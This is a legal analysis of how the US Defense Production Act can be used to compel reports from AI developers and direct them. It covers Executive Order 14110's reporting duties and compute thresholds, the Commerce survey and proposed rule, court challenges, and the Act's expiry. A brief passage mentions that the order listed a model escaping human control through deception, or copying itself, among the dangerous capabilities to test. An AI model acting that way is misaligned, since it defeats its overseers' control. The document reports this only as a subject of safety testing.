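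Section 705 gives the president wide discretion over what information to ask for, but the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. He could use the section to find out how many missile parts a factory can make, for example, but not whether its owner has paid his taxes. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". Before any inquiry, officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

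If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to testify or produce documents. If the company disobeys that order, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it for each day it does not comply. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as refusing a rated order. Congress last raised the maximum criminal fine in 1992, from $1,000 to $10,000, so a contempt order would be a greater threat to a large AI developer. Under section 706, the government can also get an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to.

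Officials may not disclose information that the president deems confidential, or that the company supplying it asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

The general rule does not specify whether one agency may pass a company's answers to another. In 1953 Congress barred the Korean War price-control office from disclosing certain information "either to the public or to another Federal agency", and it repealed that passage in 1992. The general rule contains no such ban on sharing between agencies, which suggests that they may share answers with each other.

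### Industrial base surveys

The government mostly uses section 705 to conduct surveys rather than issue subpoenas. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has completed more than 60 surveys of industries and technologies under the Act since 1986. The bureau sends a questionnaire to companies in an industry that matters to defense and uses the answers to write a study. Typical questions cover employment, finances, suppliers, production and research.

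The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey program has about 28,000 respondents, who spend an average of 11 hours on each response, according to its 2025 notice *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. The bureau says many other agencies rely on its surveys because they lack the staff to do the work or the legal authority to make companies answer.

A current example is a survey of additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The Department of Defense and the Bureau began surveying about 500 manufacturers, printer makers and suppliers on November 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The military has to approve a printed part's raw material, machine, software and finished shape, which can take years. The survey covers investment,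 how heavily companies use their machines, where they get metal powder and how they integrate software. Officials plan to use the answers to write common approval standards and decide where to invest.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for these surveys, a company that gives only totals when asked for details has not complied, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse it from answering. The Bureau can grant extensions, usually of no more than two weeks, and it can exempt some companies, including those that have been in business for less than a year. That exemption would matter more for AI developers than for makers of metal powder, because a new AI company can raise enough money to train a large model within its first year.

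### What Biden ordered developers to report

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President), in 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them.

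The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, predicting parts of its training data instead of relying on human labels. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

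A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This was sensible because anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to train its safeguards away.

Developers had to give the government information, on an ongoing basis, about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attacks
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them from theft
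- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The wording covered tests a company "has conducted", so until then a developer that had run no tests on a subject had no results to report.

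Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The requirement applied to cloud companies and individuals as well as AI developers.

### The thresholds, with a worked case

Nobody can be sure that a model is dangerous before it exists, so Biden also set thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined new ones. A model crossed the general threshold if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but a specialized biology model can probably become capable with much less computing than a general one.

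A computing cluster met the order's threshold if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold.

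A developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

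6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The run is 20 percent above the threshold, so the developer has to report it. A cluster that just met the reporting threshold for clusters would take about 14 days to complete the run at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of top speed this one would take about 35 days.

The developer could avoid reporting the run by training on a fifth less data. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the run would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to do this, much as Nvidia had designed chips to stay just within American export limits. The total also depends on how operations are counted. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one step. If the developer could count that step as one operation, it could report the original run as 6 × 10^25 operations,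 half the total. The Commerce Department later proposed to count the step as two.

The general threshold was high for 2023. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/318 of the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, a Biden administration official said at a briefing that the threshold would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation.

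### From the first survey to the revocation

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the administration had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) reported the same day that there was still no common standard for the tests. Companies had agreed on the subjects they would test but could each test them differently, so officials would have struggled to compare companies' results.

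In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to turn the survey into a permanent reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would email the Bureau about any reportable training run or cluster it planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete a response that the Bureau found incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

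The proposal also changed some of the thresholds:

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
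| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Outside groups asked for additional reporting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommended in its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, that developers report unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it. IAPS, a policy institute, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outsiders. Both suggestions addressed real weaknesses, since quarterly reports can arrive late and a company may be reluctant to report its own mistakes.

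The Bureau of Industry and Security appears never to have finalized the proposal. It would have added section 702.7 to the survey rules, but the last numbered section in the copy on the Bureau's website in July 2026 is 702.6. That copy is good but not conclusive evidence, because it cites the Act by section numbers that the U.S. Code no longer uses and so may be out of date.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could give the same instruction without going to Congress.

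### Who reported, and what they reported

The public knows very little about the reports. In its proposal, the Bureau mentioned companies that had completed the January survey but did not name them or say how many there were. It estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

MuckRock's *AI disclosures* is a public records request to the Commerce Department for reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had filed one. The requester's list is plausible, but it isn't evidence that those companies filed reports. The request also faced a serious obstacle, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats both survey answers and the fact that a company took part as exempt from public records law.

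The Bureau wrote in its proposal that the general threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". So in early 2024 companies probably had few or no test results for models above the threshold, and the survey may have produced more information about plans, clusters and security. Companies could also have described tests of smaller models. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the Bureau considered the information "vital" after what it called a pilot survey. But the Bureau wanted to keep collecting the information, and outsiders cannot check its judgment.

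### Whether safety reports served the Act's purposes

Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis almost immediately. In November 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster asked whether the Act authorized compelled disclosures of this kind. Another firm's briefing, Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023), cited an essay in which John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution called the order a "concerning expansion" of the Act.

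The most detailed criticism is Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad, but points out that information demanded under it must help the president enforce or administer the Act. Mehra reads the Act as meant to ensure the availability of goods and services critical to national defense, and argues that AI was not scarce, citing more than $214 billion in AI revenue in the year after the order. Mehra concludes that the government mainly wanted the information to prepare future regulation.

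Mehra takes a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1990s case about an order President Clinton issued under a federal procurement law. Mehra reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus", or link, between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Under that test, the government would need to show more than that the country would benefit from knowing more about AI.

The Bureau answered in its 2024 proposal by tying each type of report to defense supply. Military contractors were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and security software, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether to encourage more. An unreliable model could cause a weapon accident, so officials needed test results to decide which models contractors could use. They needed security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model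 the military relied on. They also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used them.

These arguments are fairly strong for the first three kinds of information. A buyer of aircraft engines wants to know whether they fail, and that clearly has to do with supply. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. The government learns little about whether a chatbot will work in a tank by testing whether it can help a terrorist make a biological weapon. But the Act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the test results are more relevant to those.

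Mehra's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, specifically the passages about fraud, discrimination, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content. In section 4.2, Biden stated the aim as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. A court would probably give that passage more weight because it introduces the reporting duty.

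However, the administration made public statements that a challenger could have used. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That sounds like the goal of a consumer safety regulator. The Bureau published its defense-supply explanation more than seven months later, and a skeptical judge might have suspected that lawyers had come up with it afterward.

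The two sides disagree less about the power to demand information than about the reasons for using it. Mehra thinks a court would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the president issued it to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order could cover much of the same information as Biden's.

Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. There is little evidence that the cost would be vast. The Bureau estimated that its proposal would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a company that can afford to train a frontier model could easily afford to comply.

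### Whether an ongoing duty counts as a survey

The January 2024 questionnaire looked much like the Bureau's other surveys, but the quarterly reports proposed that year would not have. The Bureau's rules define a survey as a request for information that supports an assessment of an industry and "the development of a corresponding study". A survey of 3D printing, for example, ends when the Bureau has written its study. Under the 2024 proposal, AI developers would have reported much as banks do to their regulators, continuing for as long as they trained large models, whether or not the Bureau ever wrote a study.

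The government's best reply is that section 705 does not limit the government to surveys. The statute allows the president to get information "by regulation" and to require "the keeping of such records", which a company can only do over time. Under Congress's 2003 sentence on industry studies, the president's authority "includes" them, which does not exclude other inquiries. The Bureau also described its plan as an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", arguing that the technology was changing too fast for a single study to stay useful. The definition of a survey appears only in the Bureau's regulations, which the Bureau was proposing to amend.

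The government has the better argument on the text, but a court would still have to decide whether repeated reports were necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. The government might find that harder to show in the tenth quarter than in the first. By then, officials would need to point to a use they had made of the earlier reports under the Act, such as funding a project or choosing which models contractors could use. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted that the proposal raised the possibility of government funding based on the data. Such funding would have been a conventional use of Title III and the best evidence that the reports had a purpose under the Act.

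The Paperwork Reduction Act also posed a more technical problem. Under the Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. The Bureau planned to use the number it already had for its ordinary surveys. A developer could have objected that the budget office had approved that number for occasional questionnaires about jobs and production, not quarterly reports about biological weapons tests. The Bureau could then have applied for a separate number, so the objection would probably have only delayed the reports.

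### Whether compelled reports violate the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether requiring the AI reports violated the amendment, but cases about other industries suggest how the arguments might have gone.

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The law required businesses to give opinions on what might harm children. The reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied. An AI developer could have made a similar complaint, because a red-team report describes harmful things a model might write and the company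 has to judge how harmful they are.

Defenders could answer that the government has always made businesses report facts to it, in tax returns, drug trials and accident reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's First Amendment challenge to reporting holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court treated a report to a regulator as very different from a statement a company must make to the public. Section 705 has a confidentiality rule backed by criminal penalties, so the AI reports were closer to the reports in that case than to a public warning label.

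A developer would probably lose if it refused on free speech grounds to report facts such as the number of operations in a training run, the location of a cluster or the score on a test. It would have a better chance if the government asked for its opinion, such as whether someone could "easily" modify its model to be dangerous. The 2023 order mostly required facts, although the Bureau could have asked for opinions in its follow-up questions.

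### What the government could do about a bad result

The order gave officials no power to halt a training run, or to delay, withdraw or change a model, even if its developer reported that it gave a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Section 4.2 set reporting duties and let the Secretary of Commerce revise the thresholds for them. Its provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which relied on a different statute, dealt only with reports and identity checks. Elsewhere, the order directed NIST to write guidelines for developers and the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend to the president rules on training and releasing models.

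The order set no test score that models had to achieve, although Buchanan told Boak that companies "need to meet that bar", meaning that their systems had to be safe before release. A developer could report an alarming result and release the model the next day without violating the order.

The government also could not have used an injunction to make a developer retrain a dangerous model. Section 706 applies to violations of the Act, and making a dangerous model does not violate it. A court could order the developer to complete its report.

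The Bureau's proposal said it could use the information to consider whether to invest in defenses against the dangerous capability, decide which models were safe enough for defense contractors, and check whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. The Bureau identified no power to make a developer add missing safeguards. The Under Secretary who runs the Bureau could have warned the public after determining that secrecy would harm the national defense, and officials could have asked the company to fix the problem. They would have needed another law to do anything more forceful. The law firm Arnold & Porter expected the reports to help the Commerce Department design export controls, for example.

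Officials might also have learned of a danger too late. Suppose the developer had answered all the Bureau's questions by mid-May and discovered the pathogen problem on June 1. Under the 2024 proposal, its next quarterly notice would have been due on July 15. If the Bureau had sent its questions that day, the developer would have had until August 14 to answer, more than ten weeks after the discovery. The Bureau could have asked sooner under section 705, but it would have needed some reason to suspect a problem.

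Mehra objects to Biden's order as overreach but suggests that a president could use the Act to require developers to "evaluate and train" their models to counter enemy cyberattacks. That would intrude far more than requiring a quarterly report, since the government would be deciding part of what a model learns. Mehra does not identify a provision that would allow this, and Section 705 can't, because it covers only obtaining information.

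Section 705 might support a more modest step that Biden did not take. He asked developers for their own test results, but the statute also lets the president inspect "property". A model's weights are a company's property, so the government could argue that its experts may examine them and run their own tests. The developer would reply that Congress meant to let inspectors look around a factory, not operate its most valuable machine for weeks. It could also point out that section 705 lets a court enforce a subpoena only by ordering testimony or documents, although the government might try to avoid this limit by seeking an injunction under section 706. If the government won, it could inspect a model over the developer's objection, which is one part of a correction right. Its experts could confirm that the model helped with pathogens, but they could not change the weights.

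## Legal limits: the Act's own text, the courts and Congress

If a developer refused to let officials test its weights, or to retrain a model for the army, a judge would have to decide whether the Act authorized the demand. Judges have said little about the Act since the 1950s, so lawyers must predict the ruling from the Act's wording and from cases about other statutes.

The Act contains a few outright prohibitions. Section 104 bars wage and price controls without prior approval from Congress. It also bars the government from using Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities, unless the president or a cabinet-level official he designates authorizes it. The 2012 executive order on the Act gave that authority to the Secretary of Defense, who cannot delegate it. A contracting officer therefore could not use a rated order alone to make a developer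 supply a biology model for that kind of work. Most of the other limits depend on how a court reads the Act's broader language.

### Challenging an order in court

A company that ignores an order risks prosecution. Rozenshtein, drawing on an observation by Charlie Bullock, expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. The developer would then seek a longer injunction, for which it would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it.

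Complying under protest makes sense if the order is for server capacity, because the developer can take the capacity back if it wins in court. It makes much less sense if the order is for model weights, because once a department has a copy, the developer cannot be sure of recovering every copy made from it. The developer would therefore need a judge to hear the case before the delivery date, and it would have a good argument that the harm was irreparable.

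A developer would find it harder to argue that the public interest is on its side. Lower courts had restricted the Navy's sonar training in order to protect whales, but the Supreme Court lifted those restrictions in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), largely because it deferred to senior officers about the training the fleet needed. A developer would probably face a sworn statement from a senior defense official that troops needed its model.

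The developer's options in court would also depend on who signed the order. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. But the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that law. If the president signed the order, the developer would sue the official who had to carry it out and argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the president's powers under the Defense Production Act. It could not challenge the order merely as arbitrary.

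### The exemption from ordinary rulemaking

Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contain the ordinary procedures for making rules and holding hearings. Under the simpler procedure that replaces them, an agency must publish a proposed regulation and take comments for at least 30 days. If it finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make this impracticable, it can issue a temporary regulation immediately and take comments before making it final.

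The exemption does not cover sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review, so a developer could still argue in court that a Commerce Department regulation went beyond the Act or had no reasonable basis.

The exemption matters most for protections that exist only in regulations. For example, Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply. In an emergency, Commerce could suspend that rule for AI models without first hearing from developers, who would then have to rely on the Act itself.

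### What courts leave to the president

The president may use the Title I powers as he "deems" necessary or appropriate. Courts tend to read such wording as granting wide discretion. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the law gave them no standard to apply, but that the employee could still bring constitutional claims. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on entry to the country under an immigration statute with similarly deferential wording.

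A judge would therefore be very unlikely to reconsider whether the army needs a language model. The judge would also largely defer to the president on whether a developer is "capable" of performing a contract, since that is mostly a factual question.

The Act lets the president decide whether an allocation is necessary, but not what counts as an allocation. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The government would therefore have a large advantage in arguing that the military needed a retrained model, but a much smaller one in arguing that "acceptance and performance" of a contract covers retraining.

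An older case under the Act gives the government more support. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because it had given military orders priority. Eastern sued and won a large verdict, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 1976, giving weight to the government's long practice of asking suppliers informally to put military work first. However, the manufacturer had cooperated and was using the Act as a defense, so the court did not have to decide how far the government could push a company that refused.

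### The steel seizure of 1952

The best-known case about presidential control of industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike over wages. On April 8, hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

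Truman's lawyers defended the seizure under his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief, not under a statute. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither.

The Defense Production Act was relevant in Youngstown because in 1952 it still contained Title II, the requisition power. Justice Black noted that two statutes, the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act of 1948, let the president take property under certain conditions, and that the government admitted it had not met them. The government had called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis, which weakened its argument by suggesting that Truman had a lawful option and chose not to use it.

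Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than Black's. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. He put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could seize industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, thought Truman was trying to carry out the defense programs Congress had enacted, which depended on steel.

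*Youngstown* is a weak basis for challenging an ordinary order under the Act, though lawyers sometimes cite it as a general barrier to government control of AI companies. A department that places a valid rated order has Congress's authorization, so its power is at its greatest. The case helps a developer only after the developer has persuaded the judge that the order goes beyond what the Act allows.

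The Youngstown ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills would help a developer considerably if a president tried to take over the company or its weights outright. When Truman seized the mills, the Act contained a requisition power he could have used. Congress has since repealed that power, so a president could no longer use the Act to take ownership of a model. A developer would argue that the repeal expressed Congress's will. The government would reply that repealing a power does not forbid its use under another authority, and it could point to the Selective Service Act, which still lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders.

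### Major questions and the tariff ruling

A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Mehra raised it against Biden's reporting order. The Supreme Court's most recent major test of the doctrine was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs.

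Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that the law never mentions tariffs, that no earlier president had used it to impose them, and that by the government's own account trillions of dollars were at stake. Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

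Roberts's opinion used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but a majority of the Court did not, contrary to what Rozenshtein wrote five days after the ruling. A developer that relied on the doctrine alone would start with three votes, and at least one dissenter, Kavanaugh, has written that it does not belong in national security cases either. To win five votes, the developer would need an argument from the Act's text that justices who dislike the doctrine could accept.

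The government would argue that the Defense Production Act differs from the tariff law, which did not mention the power the president claimed. The Act explicitly lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, reorder their work and divert their goods. Rozenshtein calls it "an explicit economic-direction statute." Congress has also renewed it dozens of times, knowing that presidents had used it on whole industries.

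The developer would answer that Congress authorized compulsion only over supply. The Act does not mention AI safety or model design, and before AI, presidents had not used it to decide how a private product should behave for all buyers. *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) would support this argument. A public health law let officials make whatever regulations they judged "necessary" to stop disease from spreading, and the government used it to ban many evictions during the pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked the ban because the law's next sentence gave examples such as fumigation and pest control, which suggested a much narrower power. A developer could likewise argue for a narrow reading of the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary, because the surrounding words concern distribution.

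Both arguments are good, but they apply to different orders. The doctrine should not be a problem for a department that orders ordinary access to a model, because Congress clearly authorized priority orders and the stakes are modest. It would be a serious obstacle to a scheme in which no company could get AI chips without a federal safety license, because the government would be relying on one word in a clause about allocation to regulate an entire industry.

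It is less clear whether an order to one developer to change one model raises a major question. The government would say that a single contract does not. The developer would ask the court to consider the power behind the order, which would let a president rewrite any widely used model by calling the change a defense contract. In the tariff case, Roberts looked at the whole power the government claimed, so he would probably agree with the developer on that point, but it is far from certain that a majority would.

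### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. An owner usually cannot use it to stop a lawful taking, but can sue for money afterward, normally in the Court of Federal Claims. If no law authorized the taking, the owner can ask a judge to block it, as the steel companies did.

Most orders under the Act would not lead to a compensation dispute, because they are contracts and the government pays. A developer that sells a department model access at its usual price loses little. Other customers who lose capacity have a stronger complaint but little legal recourse. In 1917 the government requisitioned the entire output of a steel company that had promised steel plate to the Omnia Commercial Company at a low price. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that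 the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract, and owed Omnia nothing. A business that loses access to a model because of a rated order would be in much the same position.

A developer would also struggle to get compensation for an order that only stopped it from using its equipment. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines it considered nonessential, hoping the miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself. Courts might well treat a directive to pause a training run the same way. If the government diverted the idle chips to its own work, the developer's claim would be much stronger.

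Weights raise the hardest questions about compensation. They are valuable partly because competitors do not have them, which makes them a kind of trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about a pesticide. The Court held that the agency could owe compensation for disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure.

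A developer forced to hand over its weights would therefore have a strong claim, especially if the government shared them with a rival contractor. It would have a weaker claim if officials only tested the model on the developer's premises and kept the results secret, because the developer's secrets would keep their value.

The government might try to avoid paying by treating the handover as a condition, for example by allocating chips only to developers that gave it a copy of their weights. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) would make this difficult. The department had required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Supreme Court held that this was still a taking because selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government. Buying chips on the open market is not a special government benefit either.

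A court would then have to set a price. Just compensation is normally the market value of what the owner lost, but developers rarely sell copies of their best models' weights. The developer might point to the cost of training and all the revenue it expected to earn. The government would say it took only a copy and the developer could still sell access. The most useful evidence would probably be the price of licenses that let cloud companies host a model, adjusted for the risk that the government's copy might leak. The sum could be large, but a department that badly wanted the weights might pay it.

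### The expiry date

Congress has recently renewed the Act only for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a lapse in October and November 2025, after which Congress restored the powers until January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization law then extended them to September 30, 2026.

The next extension came in a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed it 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1. The president signed it the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In the text the House approved, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a one-sentence section changes the Defense Production Act's expiry date in section 717(a)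 from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026.

Congress does not appear to have extended the powers again as of December 8, 2026, three days before they were due to expire. Two bills drafted that day could include another extension. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would continue government funding until March 19, 2027, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the next annual defense bill. Extending government funding would not automatically extend the Defense Production Act, because section 717(a) sets a separate expiration date that Congress would also have to change.

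Such short extensions can affect a lawsuit. Suppose a developer received an order on December 1 and a judge blocked it on December 3 with a temporary restraining order, which can last 14 days. The block could run until December 17, six days after the government's power was due to end. If Congress let the Act lapse, the case might end without a ruling on what the Act allows.

### What survives a lapse

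The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that do not expire, which are sections 104, 707, 708 and 721 in the Act's own numbering. A lapse would affect the main provisions as follows:

| Section | Subject | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Priority orders, compelled acceptance and allocation | Expires |
| 103 | Criminal penalties under Title I | Expires |
| 104 | Limits on price controls and on chemical and biological warfare work | Survives |
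| 301–303 | Loan guarantees, loans and purchases | Expire |
| 705 | Reports, records and testimony | Expires |
| 706 | Injunctions against violations | Expires |
| 707 | Protection from liability for complying with orders | Survives |
| 708 | Voluntary agreements between companies | Survives |
| 721 | Review of foreign takeovers | Survives |

During a lapse, the government could not issue new rated orders under the Act or send AI developers a new mandatory survey. It could still carry out contracts it had already signed, because section 717 preserves them. It is less clear whether an existing order would keep its priority over other customers' orders, since section 101, which creates that priority, would have expired. A cautious developer would probably continue to fill the existing order first until Congress acted.

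The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that relied on other laws, including the Selective Service Act provision that Black had mentioned in *Youngstown*, to put military orders first. That provision covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces and does not mention services. It would work well for chips, but a developer that only sells access to a model on its own servers could argue that it supplies neither an article nor a material.

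### The House bill to change the Act

The House's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) is the main proposal for a longer renewal. Five members from both parties introduced it on February 25, 2026, and the Financial Services Committee reported an amended version on April 15. It would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031.

The bill would require an emergency only to use section 101(b), which applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The emergency could be a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as covering all of Title I, which is broader than the bill's text. A president would need an emergency to ration AI chips among all American buyers, and the rationing could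 last no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. The Department of Defense could still place a rated order with an AI developer without an emergency.

Even a wider emergency requirement would not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. Some of the bill's less noticed changes could matter more to AI developers.

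The bill would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," from section 705, the Act's information-gathering provision, and leave only "necessary." The Bureau of Industry and Security would then have a harder time defending a requirement for quarterly reports on training runs. The bill would also bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which could complicate inspections of training data that may contain a lot of it.

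The bill would make similar but smaller changes to Title I. It would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could act only when he deems an order necessary. Courts would probably defer to that judgment much as they do now. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing an order to $100,000, the figure FEMA proposed in 2024.

The bill would narrow the section 709 exemption so that regulations under the Act had to follow the ordinary rulemaking process. But it would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies." It takes its definition of that term from the rules on foreign takeovers, which cover certain export-controlled technologies, so a model might or might not qualify. If it did, an agency could try to waive the regulation that lets a developer refuse to supply something it does not sell.

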